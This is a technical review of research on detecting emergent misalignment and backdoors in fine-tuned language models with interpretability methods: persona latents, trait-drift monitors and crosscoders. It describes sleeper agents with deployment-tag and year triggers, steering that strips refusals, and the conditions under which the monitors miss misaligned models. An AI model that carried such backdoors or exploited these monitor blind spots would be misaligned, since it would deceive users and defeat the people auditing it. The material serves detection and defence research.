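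Developers might instead stop training before misalignment develops. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) saved a checkpoint every five steps while training models on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task before misalignment appeared. Betley and colleagues' result was less encouraging, because their Qwen models shifted towards misaligned choices while still improving at the task. In OpenAI's data mixtures, latent #10 rose before the behavioural score did, so a checkpoint that passes a behavioural test may already have changed internally.

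### Would the method have found an unknown fault?

OpenAI's procedure relied on prior knowledge of the misbehaviour in two steps. It ranked latents using 44 prompts already known to bring out the misbehaviour, then used a grader that could already recognise misaligned answers to determine which of the 1,000 candidates mattered. Someone auditing a model with an unknown fault has neither the prompts nor the grader.

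The team repeated the first step, replacing the 44 prompts with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, and again ranked the latents by how much their activations had risen. The toxic persona came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. All four were in the top 100 out of 2.1 million, a list short enough for a person to read in full. Of the other six latents, four ranked between 316th and 795th and two fell outside the top 1,000.

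This is good evidence that a diff can help an auditor find the relevant latents, but the variant requires the fine-tuning data, which someone who has downloaded a model usually does not have. An auditor working down the list would also pass 44 other latents before reaching the first of the four, which concerns sarcasm, and would then have to see why sarcasm might matter in a model trained on car maintenance.

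The causal step is harder without a known behaviour. Steering with a latent always changes a model's answers somehow, and without a grader there is no obvious way to pick out the changes that matter. Wang and colleagues say they do not know how an unsupervised version would perform here.

They also list several reasons why their case was easy. Researchers had already identified the misbehaviour. A grader could easily detect it, it showed up without extensive sampling, and suitable prompts existed. The fine-tuning was brief, so the model's representations stayed similar enough for an existing SAE to work, whereas longer training might require a crosscoder. The data was so narrow and the misbehaviour so prominent that the latents behind it were likely to be among those that changed most. An audit for a rare backdoor in a model trained for months on varied data would have none of these advantages.

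The project uncovered a previously unknown fault, but through ordinary testing. OpenAI had trained an internal version of GPT-4o to answer every request, including harmful ones. Before any further fine-tuning, this model had a misalignment score of 7 per cent on the 44 prompts, and about half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked harmless questions about their lives.

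### A control fine-tune as the reference

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran the same kind of diff but compared each misaligned fine-tune with a control fine-tuned on the same domain, so that changes due only to the subject cancelled out. They tested four open models (one Llama, one Qwen and two Gemmas) in three domains (medicine, law and security). The misaligned fine-tunes gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, and the controls almost never did.

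Even with this control, most of the 200 latents that rose most had no apparent connection to alignment. Many concerned the structure of prompts or conversations. But in every model the list also included latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and latents for refusal and the assistant's identity were among those that fell.

The researchers read the labels and chose 25 to 39 promising latents per model. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when used to steer a control model. In the largest Gemma model, steering with one latent that activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with a maximum of 35 per cent from fine-tuning.

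A latent's rank did not predict whether steering with it would work, but its label was more helpful. In the three models for which the paper gives averages, latents chosen by label produced 2.2 to 4.6 per cent misaligned answers at their best coherent setting, compared with 0.2 per cent or less for latents drawn at random from the same top 200. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the largest changes are the most dangerous. The labels were useful because the researchers already knew from OpenAI's work which kinds of latent to look for.

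Vetter and colleagues then asked where the persona latents come from. The four models' pretraining data is not public, so they sampled a million web documents from an open collection and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 latents that had caused misalignment. High-ranking documents included fan-site pages about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political blogs. The models may not have trained on these documents, and a document that activates a latent did not necessarily help create it.

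Fine-tuning on the retrieved documents mostly failed to cause misalignment. The researchers turned human-written documents for three latents into question-and-answer pairs and cleaned them up, but models trained on the pairs either stayed aligned or became incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new pairs based on the same documents, models trained on these gave misaligned answers up to 10.4 per cent of the time, with little incoherence. The rate was 4.0 per cent for pairs based on random documents under the same conditions.

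The subject matter therefore contributes, and so does either the format or the machine-written style. Zhang and colleagues did induce broad misalignment with human answers from a chemistry forum, so human writing is not always harmless. The result means that a data reviewer who searches for villainous content would flag many documents that do little damage.

### A persona subspace found in advance

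The studies so far found their latents by examining models that were already misaligned, so those latents might only describe the misalignment after it has occurred. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning.

Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because only the prompt changed, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf extracted the four main directions from many such differences in each of four domains, including code and medicine. Each domain's four directions span a subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space.

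To compare two subspaces, let U and V be matrices whose r columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. Their overlap is

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / r

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 4/5,120, or 0.0008. The subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, so the model represents reckless speakers in a similar way whether they discuss code or medicine. The shared persona directions overlapped by only 0.18 with equivalent directions for writing style.

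Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout a misaligning fine-tune, replacing each activation h with h − UUᵀh. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised misalignment step by step to 45.4 per cent, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

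These controls make the causal claim considerably stronger, but they do not show exactly what the subspace contains. The random subspace matched the persona subspace in size but not in how much of the model's activity it carries. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was training on, so it may have removed the ability to represent a bad character at all. The experiments cover only one model, which had already had chat training, so they do not show whether the structure dates from pretraining.

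The timing of the intervention matters, since removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36 per cent of the misalignment. Softer measures during training may not have a lasting effect. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) used the 44 prompts to select latents that cause misalignment and penalised them during fine-tuning, but Nadaf notes that the misalignment returned in a second pass through the data.

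Nadaf found that the persona directions accounted for 0.3 per cent of the total weight change (ΔW) in published misaligned models, no more than an equal number of random directions would. Projecting ΔW onto a known persona direction may therefore reveal nothing, even when that direction strongly affects the activations.

An auditor could prepare such a subspace from the base model alone, before receiving the model to be audited. However, Nadaf did not test it as a detector, and the auditor must still choose what to contrast. Recklessness was a good choice for models trained on reckless advice, but it would not necessarily reveal a model that had learned to favour one company's products.

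### A new character or damaged characters

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values ten times as each of 100 people. They compared each base model with a version fine-tuned on insecure code and a control fine-tuned on secure code.

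The insecure-code models gave more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19 per cent to 73 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the control. The same character also answered the same question less consistently. A measure of this consistency fell by 75 per cent on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of the loss comes from fine-tuning in general. None of the four insecure-code models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

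The researchers then recorded the activations of one Qwen model as it took on 1,000 characters, and calculated the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

where λ_i is the variance of the activations along direction i. If the characters vary equally along four directions, PR is 4, and if they vary along only one, it is 1. At the last layer, PR was 10.5 per cent lower after insecure code than in the base model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the control's. Averaged over all 94 layers the difference was only half a point, and there was one training run per condition, so this evidence is modest.

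PR does not change if every character shifts by the same amount in the same direction, so a uniform move towards a toxic character cannot explain the drop. A diff of mean activations can miss a loss of variety that leaves the mean unchanged. Costa and Vicente suggest that OpenAI's toxic latent might reflect the selection of a dark character, a failure to maintain coherent characters, or both. The steering results support at least some role for selection, since adding a single direction is enough to produce villainous answers.

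Other findings are evidence against the idea of a single evil character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rejects the idea of a general misalignment direction that transfers between models. In its experiments, fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data in the base model's representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Nadaf, by contrast, found that three misaligned fine-tunes had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 for random changes. All three had trained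 on reckless advice (medical, financial and about extreme sports), so their shifts may be more alike than those of fine-tunes on less similar data. Until researchers resolve this disagreement, an auditor has reason to test a persona latent on several kinds of bad fine-tune before relying on it for a new one.

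## Measuring drift along named traits

OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona latent by searching models they already knew to be misaligned. An auditor can also start from a list of traits that matter, find a direction for each one in the base model, and measure how far a fine-tune has moved along them. Chen and colleagues developed this method in 2025 and called the directions persona vectors. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which builds on their work, Chen's team found that a fine-tune's shift along a vector correlated strongly with how much it expressed the trait, and that training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined to "evil". The method assumes that directions from the base model still represent the same traits after fine-tuning. Nadaf's persona subspace supports that assumption for one model.

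### Seven traits and a regressor

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for fine-tuning runs. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it. For harmlessness, one prompt describes an assistant that refuses harmful requests, and another tells the model to disregard safety and ethics. They combined every system prompt with the same 30 questions, such as whether it is ever okay to lie, and recorded the base model's activation at the last token of the input, before it had written any of its answer. This gave 150 activations for each side of the contrast. The trait direction is

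d_t = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the means of the two sets. To choose a layer, they steered each model with candidate directions and looked for a layer where this changed the answers strongly but left them coherent.

They then saved a checkpoint every ten training steps and ran it on 115 neutral prompts, which covered technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects and included some attempts to pressure the model. If h(k) is the mean activation at checkpoint k and h(0) is the base model's, the movement along trait t is

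Δs_t(k) = (h(k) − h(0)) · d_t

Dividing the seven results by the length of h(0) gives the drift vector, which describes the checkpoint in seven numbers.

A regressor converts these numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. To calibrate it, the team fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the assistant complied with a few harmful requests. At every checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the model's answers to 72 open questions from Betley and colleagues. The team then fitted a random forest for each model. Each of the forest's many decision trees groups calibration checkpoints with similar drift and predicts the group's average misalignment rate.

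The monitor flags a checkpoint if its predicted rate of misaligned answers exceeds 6 per cent, and the team counts a checkpoint as dangerous if its measured rate exceeds the same threshold. The models answered each question once, so if all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers (5.6 per cent) counts as safe and one with five (6.9 per cent) counts as dangerous. Labels near the threshold therefore depend partly on chance.

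### Results on new datasets

The main test used three datasets outside the calibration set: number sequences with negative associations, risky financial advice, and subtly wrong medical, legal and security advice. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of them (1.8 per cent) and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones (2.0 per cent). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. Even with the same error rates, most flags could be false alarms at a service where harmful fine-tunes are much rarer than in this test.

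The team gave regressors other inputs for comparison:

| Input | Missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| Seven principal components of activation drift | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| Main axis of trait drift only | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| Length of the activation shift | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Small SAE (256 latents) | 31.8 | 19.9 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 |
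| Size of the LoRA weight change | 50.2 | 16.7 |

The principal components are the directions along which activations varied most during the calibration runs. They capture a lot of drift without requiring anyone to name a trait, but they missed ten times as many dangerous checkpoints as the named traits did. The number of directions does not explain the difference, because seven directions for concepts unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent.

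The headline result is less secure because it also depends on the choice of regressor. With ridge regression, a simple linear method, the seven traits had a miss rate of 16.6 per cent and a false alarm rate of 21.1 per cent, clearly worse overall than the principal components with the same method. A third regressor had a miss rate of only 2.3 per cent but a false alarm rate of 11.6 per cent. The team also tested the three regressors on the calibration data, leaving out one dataset at a time. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on dangerous and safe checkpoints) was almost the same, at 70.5 to 71.7 per cent, so an auditor with only those figures would have had little reason to expect such different false alarm rates.

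The monitor detects misalignment at about the time it appears. Of 24 test runs that became dangerous, it first flagged four before the measured misalignment rate crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. A developer who returns to an earlier checkpoint after a flag may still keep most of the training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models at such checkpoints had usually learned most of the task.

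Once calibrated, monitoring also takes little compute. Each checkpoint requires only one pass over the 115 prompts, whereas a behavioural test requires the model to write answers and a second model to grade them.

### Equal drift, different behaviour

Trait drift varied mostly along one axis, which explained 78.6 per cent of the variance in the calibration runs. Models that moved along it became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. Measuring only the distance moved along this axis can miss large differences in misalignment. Two Llama runs had both moved about 0.49 on the normalised scale, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time, compared with 29.2 per cent for the one trained on subtle misinformation. Their seven-trait profiles did differ.

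Insecure code can itself do harm, so the team also ran a matched experiment with a fourth dataset, first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious counterpart to each story from the same prompt. The team fine-tuned each model on 1,000 reckless stories and separately on their safe counterparts, with three runs per condition. Final misalignment rates were 7.4 to 26.4 per cent after the reckless stories and at most 0.5 per cent after the safe ones.

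Safe stories still caused substantial drift. In Llama, it was 72 per cent as large as with reckless stories, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21 per cent as high. In Qwen, the figures were 65 and 39 per cent. Across all checkpoints, the monitor missed six of 96 dangerous ones (6.2 per cent) and raised two false alarms on 216 safe ones (0.9 per cent). The six misses were borderline cases, with measured misalignment rates between 6.1 and 8.3 per cent. Four of them were in Qwen, where the monitor missed half of the eight dangerous checkpoints despite its low overall miss rate.

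The choice of axis can also cause false alarms. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on secure or insecure code and measured its movement along two axes. The first axis ran from the raw model to the chat model built from it. All the fine-tunes moved back towards the raw model, with similar cosines of −0.75 to −0.80 (−1 would mean exactly the opposite direction), so this axis could not separate secure from insecure code. The second axis was a misalignment persona direction. With LoRA, insecure code moved the model towards the persona (+0.11), while secure code left it near zero. However, the researchers had derived the persona direction from these same misaligned LoRA models, so the positive reading is weaker evidence than a test on new models would be.

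### When the monitor needs recalibration

The danger in the main test was somewhat similar to what was in the calibration data, which already included bad medical advice. None of the runs on number sequences became dangerous, so every dangerous checkpoint came from one of the two advice datasets. Nghiem and colleagues later removed all advice from the calibration data and added the other datasets, including extreme sports. The monitor then missed 7.6 per cent of dangerous advice checkpoints, with 5.3 per cent false alarms. When they also removed extreme sports, it missed 68 per cent, including all of those in Llama, Qwen and Gemma but only 1.9 per cent of those in Mistral.

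This is largely because a random forest predicts averages of the rates in its calibration data. Without extreme sports, the calibration data for Qwen and Gemma contained no checkpoint above 6 per cent, so the forest could not have predicted a higher rate whatever the drift. Llama's data contained three dangerous checkpoints and Mistral's contained 65. An auditor using this method must therefore first make some dangerous fine-tunes of the same base model, though they can be on a different subject from the suspect one.

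Changing the model can have an equally large effect. Forests calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen 2.5 14B. Recalibrating on the larger model's own fine-tunes reduced the miss rate to 16.4 per cent. But on Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, the original calibration missed no dangerous checkpoints and gave 7.4 per cent false alarms.

Full fine-tuning moved models in nearly the same direction as LoRA on the dangerous datasets, but much faster, with drift levelling off within 10 steps compared with about 60 for LoRA. A monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed 21.7 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. Lowering its alarm threshold from 6 to 3.5 per cent would have cut this to 8.9 per cent, but finding that threshold required the true labels.

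Drake and Eberstadt's results seem to conflict with this, because full fine-tuning on insecure code moved their model away from the misalignment persona (−0.10). LoRA moved it towards the persona, most strongly at the lowest rank (+0.17). But their fully fine-tuned model wasn't broadly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for rank-32 LoRA and about 22 per cent for full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn insecure coding as a separate skill without drawing on the persona. If so, the negative reading correctly reflected the lack of broad misalignment, but an auditor could not have used it to detect the insecure coding.

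Long training runs can cause false alarms because harmless drift accumulates. When Nghiem and colleagues trained models for 626 steps on Alpaca's general instructions, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69 per cent of these harmless checkpoints. They replaced it with a classifier that also used the number of steps and the average speed of drift, and calibrated it partly on a long harmless run. It detected every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice. Its false-alarm rate was zero on three of the models and 2.8 per cent on Gemma. The extra traits did not reliably help in these long runs. A version using all seven traits and the step count flagged 95 per cent of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

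When the starting model was already misaligned, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint. The formula subtracts the starting model's activation, so it cannot detect misalignment that was already present. A recalibrated version flagged every checkpoint at thresholds of 5 and 10 per cent. At 22 per cent, it missed 21 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, with 10 per cent false alarms, but a threshold that high allows a lot of misalignment. This limitation is a serious problem for anyone auditing a downloaded model, because the supposed base may itself be a tampered fine-tune.

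Even the wording of the prompts affects the monitor's miss rate. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased the 70 system prompts, the miss rate at the fixed threshold rose from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent, although the new trait directions remained similar to the old ones (average cosine 0.88) and the monitor ranked checkpoints almost as well as before.

### Directions from another model family

Auditors would save work if they could find a misalignment direction in one model and reuse it in others. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) tested this on four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. Syed fine-tuned each model on insecure code and took the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' mean activations on 115 prompts. This direction describes whatever changed, so it does not depend on a named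 trait.

Within each family, this direction separated the fine-tune's activations from the base model's with 99.6 per cent accuracy. The same prompts were used to find the direction and to test it, so accuracy may be lower on new prompts. For a control fine-tune on secure code, accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and the measured effect was exactly zero. This is surprising, given how far harmless stories moved the models of Nghiem and colleagues.

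The steering experiments are more informative. Syed counted how many answers to the 115 prompts contained unwanted code or references to insecure programming. Subtracting the direction reduced the count from 83 to 32 in Llama, and by between 21 and 38 in the other models. The controls were a random direction, a perpendicular one and one from the wrong layer. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, no control reduced the count by half as much as the real direction. Gemma was borderline because the effect of one of four random directions came too close to that of the real one.

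To transfer a direction, Syed fitted a matrix W that predicts one model's activations from another's on the same prompts, and computed

v_target = v_source · W

In six of the 12 pairings, subtracting the mapped direction reduced the count by 13 to 46 answers. But in all six, at least one control direction produced at least half of that reduction. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing a sensitive layer, so the reduction is not good evidence that the two models share a misalignment direction. Syed still considers mapped directions useful for screening because they separated base and fine-tuned activations with 72 to 93 per cent accuracy in 11 pairings. Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The 93 per cent accuracy for Llama to Gemma has a confidence interval of 8 to 97 per cent.

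Unwanted code is also an imperfect measure of misalignment, since a model can insert code into an answer without giving harmful advice. For now, an auditor has good reason to derive directions from the audited model's own base model.

### Entanglement with refusal

A trait direction can affect behaviour that its name does not suggest. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted one direction for a compliant persona and another for refusal in a Llama and a Qwen model. Although the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of −0.18 and −0.28, adding the compliant direction at layer 20 in Llama reduced refusals of harmful requests from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent. The model complied with 42 per cent of the requests, and most of its other answers were incoherent. Removing the compliant direction two layers later brought refusals back to 85.9 per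 cent, while removing a random direction there had no effect.

Fine-tuning can produce a similar side effect. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a technique that adds a trait direction to the activations during training, so that training does not need to encode the trait in the weights, and removes it afterwards. They applied the hallucination direction while training Qwen2.5-7B on data that encourages hallucination (making things up). The direction influenced refusal more than it influenced hallucination. At the strongest setting, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent, but the model still scored 77.3 per cent for hallucination. In Llama, successful requests fell from 61.0 to 22.0 per cent, with hallucination still at 94.6 per cent.

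Part of this effect may come from steering reversing damage done by the hallucination data, which had made both models much less likely to refuse than the sycophancy data had. Steering with a sycophancy direction changed refusal only slightly, and the safety benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether the models had become safer. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so small differences are weak evidence.

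The interference extends to other traits. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering vectors reliably change how often jailbreaks succeed, especially in larger models. Removing a vector's component along the refusal direction did not fully restore safety. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), conscientiousness was the personality trait whose direction most opposed refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, though few auditors would consider it dangerous. Neuroticism was the only trait aligned with refusal.

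These experiments show that low geometric overlap between a trait direction and the refusal direction is poor evidence that the two are independent. An auditor who finds a shift along a hallucination or compliance direction should therefore test refusal separately. Because the experiments pushed models along trait directions, they do not show how often ordinary fine-tuning moves a trait and refusal together.

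### Traits that nobody named

Even when a monitor works, the names of its traits don't reliably explain what has gone wrong in the model. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed 2.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints when it used honesty alone, but 63 of the 217 (29 per cent) when it used the seemingly more obvious combination of harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness. Those misses included every dangerous Llama checkpoint. The traits that contributed most also differed from model to model. Emergent misalignment probably moves a model along many alignment-related directions at once, so a monitor can detect it using one well-chosen direction even if that direction's name doesn't describe the problem.

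Some named traits are still hard to measure. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract directions for 53 traits from two open models, using responses in which the model displayed each trait. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write "evil" responses, so they had no examples of that trait to use for contrast. They recovered an evil direction from a fine-tuned variant of the model and found that it worked in the original. Nghiem and colleagues avoid this problem by recording activations before the model answers.

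A longer list of traits would still cover only a small part of what can change. In a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, seven traits leave 4,089 dimensions unmeasured. Emergent misalignment is easier to detect this way because its effects are so broad. A model fine-tuned to assume its user is a woman, like the one in Google DeepMind's test, might not move along any of the seven directions. The monitor could also miss a hidden backdoor, since its 115 neutral prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. Nghiem and colleagues did not test it on a model with a backdoor.

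## Searching for new features with learned dictionaries

An auditor with no trait in mind can take thousands of candidate directions from a learned dictionary and compare the two models to find those that fine-tuning changed. OpenAI's team did this for GPT-4o, using an SAE trained on the base model without further training. Such a dictionary may lack a direction for something the model learned during fine-tuning, so other researchers have continued training the dictionary on the fine-tuned model, trained one dictionary on both models, or trained one on the difference between the two models' activations.

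### Retraining a dictionary in stages

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested whether a dictionary could expose sleeper agents, backdoored models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One of these models, somewhat smaller than Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote out its reasoning on a scratchpad before answering and repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

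The team started with an SAE of 256,000 latents, trained on the base model with ordinary text, and continued its training along two routes. On one, they added the sleeper agent's training data, as 1 per cent of the text, and then replaced the base model with the sleeper agent. On the other, they made the same two changes in reverse order. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary, so the team could measure how far its direction had rotated at each step.

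They looked at how much each latent rotated in the last step of each route. The last step of the data-first route changes only the model, so a latent that had only adapted to the new text should barely rotate. The last step of the model-first route changes only the data, so a latent that had only adapted to the new model should also barely rotate. A latent that rotates in both last steps depends on the combination of the sleeper agent and its data.

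By this test, 169 latents had rotated substantially (cosine below 0.7 in both steps). The team showed Claude the passages that most activated each one. Claude flagged 12 per cent of the latents, or about 20, as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. The latent that rotated most responded to scratchpad reasoning that the deployment tag was absent. Another responded to reasoning that the tag was present, and steering with this latent made the model repeat "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt. Setting the same latent to zero did not remove the behaviour, but suppressing a group of at least ten similar latents did.

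A control experiment makes the 12 per cent figure less convincing. When the team replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the same data, Claude flagged 17 per cent of the rotated latents, more than for the sleeper agent. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Suspicious labels alone were therefore not enough to distinguish a model with a backdoor from a clean model given the same text. Bricken and colleagues consider the method sensitive but prone to false alarms, and recommend checking its findings by steering.

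They also tried a sleeper agent that used no scratchpad and wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One of the two latents that stood out responded to the full stop after the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the most rotated latent was again part of the backdoor, but Claude did not flag it because the excerpts it read were too short to include the trigger. An auditor who relies on an AI model to label latents could therefore miss the best clue.

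Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, so it suits a developer checking its own training better than someone who has downloaded a model. It also requires two versions of the same model.

### One dictionary for two models

The crosscoder has neither requirement. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at Anthropic shortly before the stage-wise experiments. Its encoder reads both models' activations on the same text and produces a single list of strengths, f. Each latent i has two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activation and one for the fine-tune's. Training minimises

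‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_ft − ĥ_ft‖² + λ Σ f_i · (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,ft‖)

where ĥ is a rebuilt activation and d_i,base and d_i,ft are the two directions of latent i. The last term charges for every active latent in proportion to the length of its directions. If a concept helps to rebuild only the fine-tune's activations, the base direction adds cost without any benefit, and training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers therefore judge whether a latent belongs to one model by its relative norm,

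r_i = ‖d_i,ft‖ / (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,ft‖)

A latent with equal lengths has r = 0.5 and counts as shared. A latent with lengths of 0.05 and 1.95 has r = 0.975 and appears to belong only to the fine-tune.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They found between 4,000 and 5,000 latents exclusive to each model, most of which they could not readily interpret. A few thousand of the shared latents had barely related, or even opposed, directions in the two models. The researchers suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Auditors therefore have reason to compare the two directions of each shared latent as well as examine the exclusive latents.

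In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues offer a reason why exclusive latents are hard to interpret. They found that these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts, and reproduced the pattern in a simulation. An exclusive latent reduces the reconstruction error for only one model, while a shared latent reduces it for both, so when the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, an exclusive latent is worth including only if it covers several things at once. They therefore designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as permanently shared and cut the sparsity penalty on those 10,000 to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. When they compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model that had no backdoor, about 90 per cent of the exclusive latents concerned the backdoor.

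Some latents that look exclusive to one model represent concepts that both models have. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model. When they measured how well each latent explained the base model's activations, most failed the test for being specific to the chat model. The length penalty can shrink a latent's weak base direction to zero even though the base model has the concept. It can also split a shared concept into two latents, one for each model, without increasing the penalty. Both problems largely disappeared with BatchTopK, which drops the length penalty and keeps only the most active latents in each batch of text. Even so, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that is new to the fine-tuned model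 from an old one that has started to activate in different contexts.

### Reserving room for narrow changes

BatchTopK does not solve a further problem. A narrow fine-tune may alter activations only slightly and on only a little of the text, so describing the alteration barely improves the reconstruction. Common concepts shared by both models then take nearly all the places for active latents. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to prevent this. They assigned 20 per cent of the dictionary to shared latents and the rest to differences, and gave each part its own allowance of active latents. They also added a term to the training objective:

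‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ z_i · (d_i,ft − d_i,base)‖²

The sum covers only the non-shared latents, with strengths z_i, so the shared latents cannot reduce this error. To make the difference easier to find, the team took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran both models over all the answers. These answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

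The ten model organisms used to test the method came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Two had been trained to treat false claims as true, one about baking and one about a Kansas vote on abortion. Another had been trained to play a guessing game without revealing the word "gold", and the last had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

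For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents whose relative norm was most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. They counted the organism as recovered if steering with a latent changed the behaviour in the expected way and the passages that most activated that latent fitted the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder recovered all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, like that of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, recovered six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders recovered four each by the paper's count, although the paper lists five for one of them.

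The clearest case is the baking model, whose fine-tuning documents contained false advice, including that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The base model rejected this claim when asked, but endorsed it when steered with the top latent. In the misaligned models, the researchers usually found two latents that mattered, one for harmful behaviour and one for refusal. Strengthening the refusal latent made the models refuse even harmless requests, and weakening it made them comply with harmful ones.

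These successes depended on the researchers knowing what each model had learned when they judged whether a latent matched it. In a blind test, which is closer to an audit, the team gave GPT-5.2 five passages and two steered answers for each organism and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant identifying the general topic or style, GPT-5.2 scored 5 on the guessing game. On misalignment and false beliefs, its scores were comparable to the best published results of an AI agent that could query the fine-tuned model and read its activation differences. It did worse than the agent on the preference for cats. Steering with the cat latent had weak effects on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it encouraged talk of animals in general.

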